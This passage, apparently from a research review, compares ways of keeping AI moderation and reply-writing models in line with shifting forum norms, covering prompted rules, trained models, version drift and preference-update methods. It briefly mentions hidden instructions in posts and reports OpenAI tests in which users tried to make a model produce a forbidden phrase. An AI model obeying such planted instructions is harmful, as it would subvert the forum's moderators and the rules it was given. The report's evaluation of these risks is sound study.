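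Only 27 of those 1,000 posts broke the rules, so the comparison can't show which kind of guidance is better. The amount of detail in the policy seems to matter more. Adding precise definitions and exceptions to the short descriptions of each violation roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Many subreddit rules are closer to the short descriptions. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' detailed instructions either, so the researchers used instructions from a company that supplies some of Bluesky's automated moderation.

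Cost shouldn't stop a small forum from using this method. Judging all 4,000 posts with a commercial model cost between $17 and $63. At that rate, a forum with 200 posts would pay less than $4 a month.

### Prompted rules against trained removals

*SLM-Mod* appears to favour training a model over prompting one. It tuned a separate set of small models for each of 15 subreddits, using 8,000 comments per subreddit, half of which moderators had removed. The best small model, Mistral NeMo, matched the moderators' decisions on 77.9% of new comments. GPT-4o, with the subreddit's rules and the preceding comment in its prompt, matched 65.8% and missed more than half of the removed comments. Adding two or four examples to its prompt helped little and sometimes made it less accurate.

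The two studies used different standards. Majumdar and colleagues created their own labels by applying Bluesky's policy, so a model that applies the policy well should score well. *SLM-Mod* used moderators' removals, which also reflect unwritten norms and inconsistent enforcement. *Decoding the Rule Book* found that moderators' real criteria for the more specific rules often can't be inferred from the written rules. An archive-trained model needs to match what members do in practice, so *SLM-Mod* is the more relevant test.

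But *SLM-Mod* put the prompted models at a disadvantage. The comments dated from May 2016 to February 2017, while the researchers downloaded the rules during the study, which they published in 2024. GPT-4o was therefore given recent rules and tested on old decisions. The small models didn't have this problem because they trained on decisions from the same nine months as the test. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, so a newer one might do better.

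The 12-point gap shows how much a trained model can gain from local decisions when norms have not changed. Drift has to lower its performance by at least that much before the prompted model becomes the better choice. The trained model was still well ahead after RedNote's simulated policy change.

A prompted model's decisions can also change when the rules haven't. *SLM-Mod* compared two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart. The later version caught 44.7% of removed comments, down from 55.7%, and no longer gave the right answer on 2,166 comments that the earlier one had gotten right. A forum that relies on a commercial model could mistake such an update for a change in its own norms. *The Gray Area* tested 11 prompt wordings and found that smaller models were more sensitive to the wording.

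Small communities may not have 4,000 removals to train on. *SLM-Mod* tested whether a community could borrow a model from another subreddit. On average, borrowed models were right 58% of the time on r/askscience and 69% on r/movies. The best borrowed model for each subreddit at least matched the best large model, but the researchers identified it from the test results, so a new forum would need some moderation decisions of its own to choose well.

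An alternative is to combine rules with training. Xin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Community Rules Be Reflected in Online Content Moderation*, gave a classifier both the post and a summary of the rules, which improved its predictions in subreddits about fashion and gaming. But they represented the rules by topics, each based on its ten most typical words. "Jokes are welcome in answers" and "jokes are not welcome in answers" could look almost identical, so the classifier might not detect that a rule had been reversed.

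Adding new rules to a trained model's prompt may also fail to change its output. Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to recognize certain kinds of unsafe content, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Majumdar and colleagues found that giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. A developer who adds a rule to an archive-trained model's prompt should check that the rule changes the model's replies.

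### Choosing an update method

The table compares the methods for a model that writes replies. No study has tested them side by side on a real change in a community's norms.

| Method | Data needed | Speed of response | Exposure to manipulation | Risk of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted DPO | Dated preference pairs | About 14 months with a monthly factor of 0.95 | Low with a slow discount, higher with a fast one | Norms with few recent examples |
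| Continual preference learning | New pairs and a copy of the old model | Slower with a stronger penalty | Depends on who votes on the new pairs | Low, but outdated norms survive too |
| Training on live responses | Responses to the model's own posts | Possibly within 50 to 250 responses | High, since a few active users can steer it | Older preferences that conflict with recent responses |
| Hard-example updates | Fresh labels for a large pool of posts | One short training run after labelling | Moderate, since wrong labels look like hard examples | Not tested on earlier data |
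| Rules in the prompt | An accurate written rule | As soon as the developer edits the prompt | Votes have no effect, but posts can contain hidden instructions | None, since the model itself doesn't change |

OpenAI's tests show that hidden instructions are a real concern. In one, a user tried to make the model write a phrase that its instructions prohibited unless a secret condition was met. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model passed 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both less often than the general models they came from. These tests took place in a chat, so they don't show how often a forum post could change a moderation decision.

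The best choice depends partly on how the norm changed. When Stack Overflow opened opinion-based questions in February 2026, a developer could have added the new rule to the model's prompt the same day, without waiting for enough new questions to retrain on. But the announcement didn't cover what members consider a good opinion-based answer, so the developer would also need members' votes or a panel's judgements. Older pairs about technical accuracy could keep their full weight in the meantime, since nothing in the announcement suggests that members care less about working code.

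Approval of humour on r/wallstreetbets changed after some members left, but there was no new rule to put in a prompt. Giving less weight to only the pairs that compare jokey and serious replies would let a model adjust without losing what it had learned about everything else. Putting rules in the prompt has a different advantage in communities that ban AI-generated text, because a developer who checks the current rules before each update will find out that the model should stop posting.
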